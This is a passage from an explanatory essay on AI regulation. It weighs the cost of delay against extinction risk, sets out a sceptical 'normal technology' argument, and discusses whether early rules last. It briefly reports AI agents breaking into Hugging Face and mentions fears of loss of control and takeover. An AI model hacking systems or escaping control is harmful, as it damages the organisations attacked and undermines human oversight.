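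Both sides also raise concerns about jobs. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Opponents of regulation warn that strict rules will drive companies and investment away. Most of the rules in dispute would have little effect on either. A safety plan or an audit doesn't stop an employer from replacing its accountants with a model, and complying with the three state laws costs too little to drive away a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

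The best case against heavy rules is that delay can also kill people. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by six months leads to 5,000 deaths, and the victims will never know that a rule was responsible. AI companies' leaders have predicted that AI will produce a century of progress in a few years, and if they are even partly right, slowing down could do enormous harm.

Suppose a one-year delay to AI would cause a million deaths. A rule that imposed the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 8,000. Someone who accepts Christiano's 10% would consider that a very small reduction. Sceptics can reply that nobody can measure so small a change, and that such calculations could justify almost any restriction. They can also ask for evidence that the particular rule would reduce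 the risk at all, which is hard to provide for a rule that binds only a few companies.

### The sceptics' reply

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that much of the debate is based on a mistaken view of how technology changes the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of change will depend mostly on people and organisations, which adapt more slowly than models improve. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, set out Narayanan and Kapoor's original view and compared AI to electricity and the internet.

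Kapoor and colleagues say that the industry's strongest critics often share the executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and therefore concentrate on slowing model development. Kapoor's group would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and into reforming institutions so that AI can do some good. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but patients will still wait years for them unless clinical trials get faster. The group is equally critical of people who protect existing arrangements for their own sake, and cites resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

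They also dispute the evidence for an imminent research explosion. AI does very well at tasks where a computer can check the answer, which helps explain its success in mathematics, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. These tests are useful evidence because they cover whole research projects, but they don't refute METR's estimate, since AI can greatly speed up a company's research while people still choose the projects. The two sides can test their disagreement again as models improve.

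Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published the essay to announce their research organisation, which will study the bottlenecks they consider neglected. They gain if readers and funders agree with them, just as safety groups gain from fear of a takeover.

Their reply is most convincing about jobs and medicine, where AI changes little until an employer or hospital adopts it. It is weaker on hacking and loss of control. Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that broke into it, and slow institutions would not have protected it. Better defences might have, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want to invest in resilience. But if models improve much faster than organisations repair their software, that is also a reason to slow AI development.

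If the sceptics are right, the contest over five companies matters less than the participants think, and decisions by hospitals, courts, employers and schools matter more.

### Whether early rules will last

Many participants also think the rules of the next few years will be hard to change, so losing now would be especially damaging. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a similar dilemma in controlling technology. People can easily change a technology's course early on, when they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and change is expensive.

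American law offers some striking examples of early rules that stayed:

- In 1957 Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. It meant the arrangement to last ten years. Congress has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065.
- In 1996 Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users post, under a provision known as Section 230. The protection remains, although some of the small companies it helped have become giants.
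- In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

The internet tax ban is the closest parallel to the June 2026 proposal to preempt state AI laws for three years, and it supports critics' doubts that the preemption would expire.

AI rules have so far changed quickly. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. New York rewrote its RAISE Act within months, the EU postponed its high-risk rules, and Newsom's administration has already recommended tougher measures than SB 53. Voluntary promises have not lasted either, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after about two and a half years.

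Both lists are short and hand-picked, so they can't show how often early rules survive, but they do suggest that the type of rule matters. A liability shield or a ban on state laws gives a large industry a benefit to defend, and repealing it usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. An executive order has no such protection. A disclosure law is somewhere in between, because the companies that pay to comply would rather weaken it, and the public that benefits is less organised. The safety groups therefore have good reason to worry more about preemption than about an imperfect audit requirement, which a later legislature could improve.

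The amount of time available also matters. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, Congress can pass a modest law, watch how it works and amend it several times, but it may not have time for a second attempt if the AI Futures Project is right. For example, if the president signed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, most of its requirements would begin more than a year after the group forecasts that AI will start doing the companies' research.
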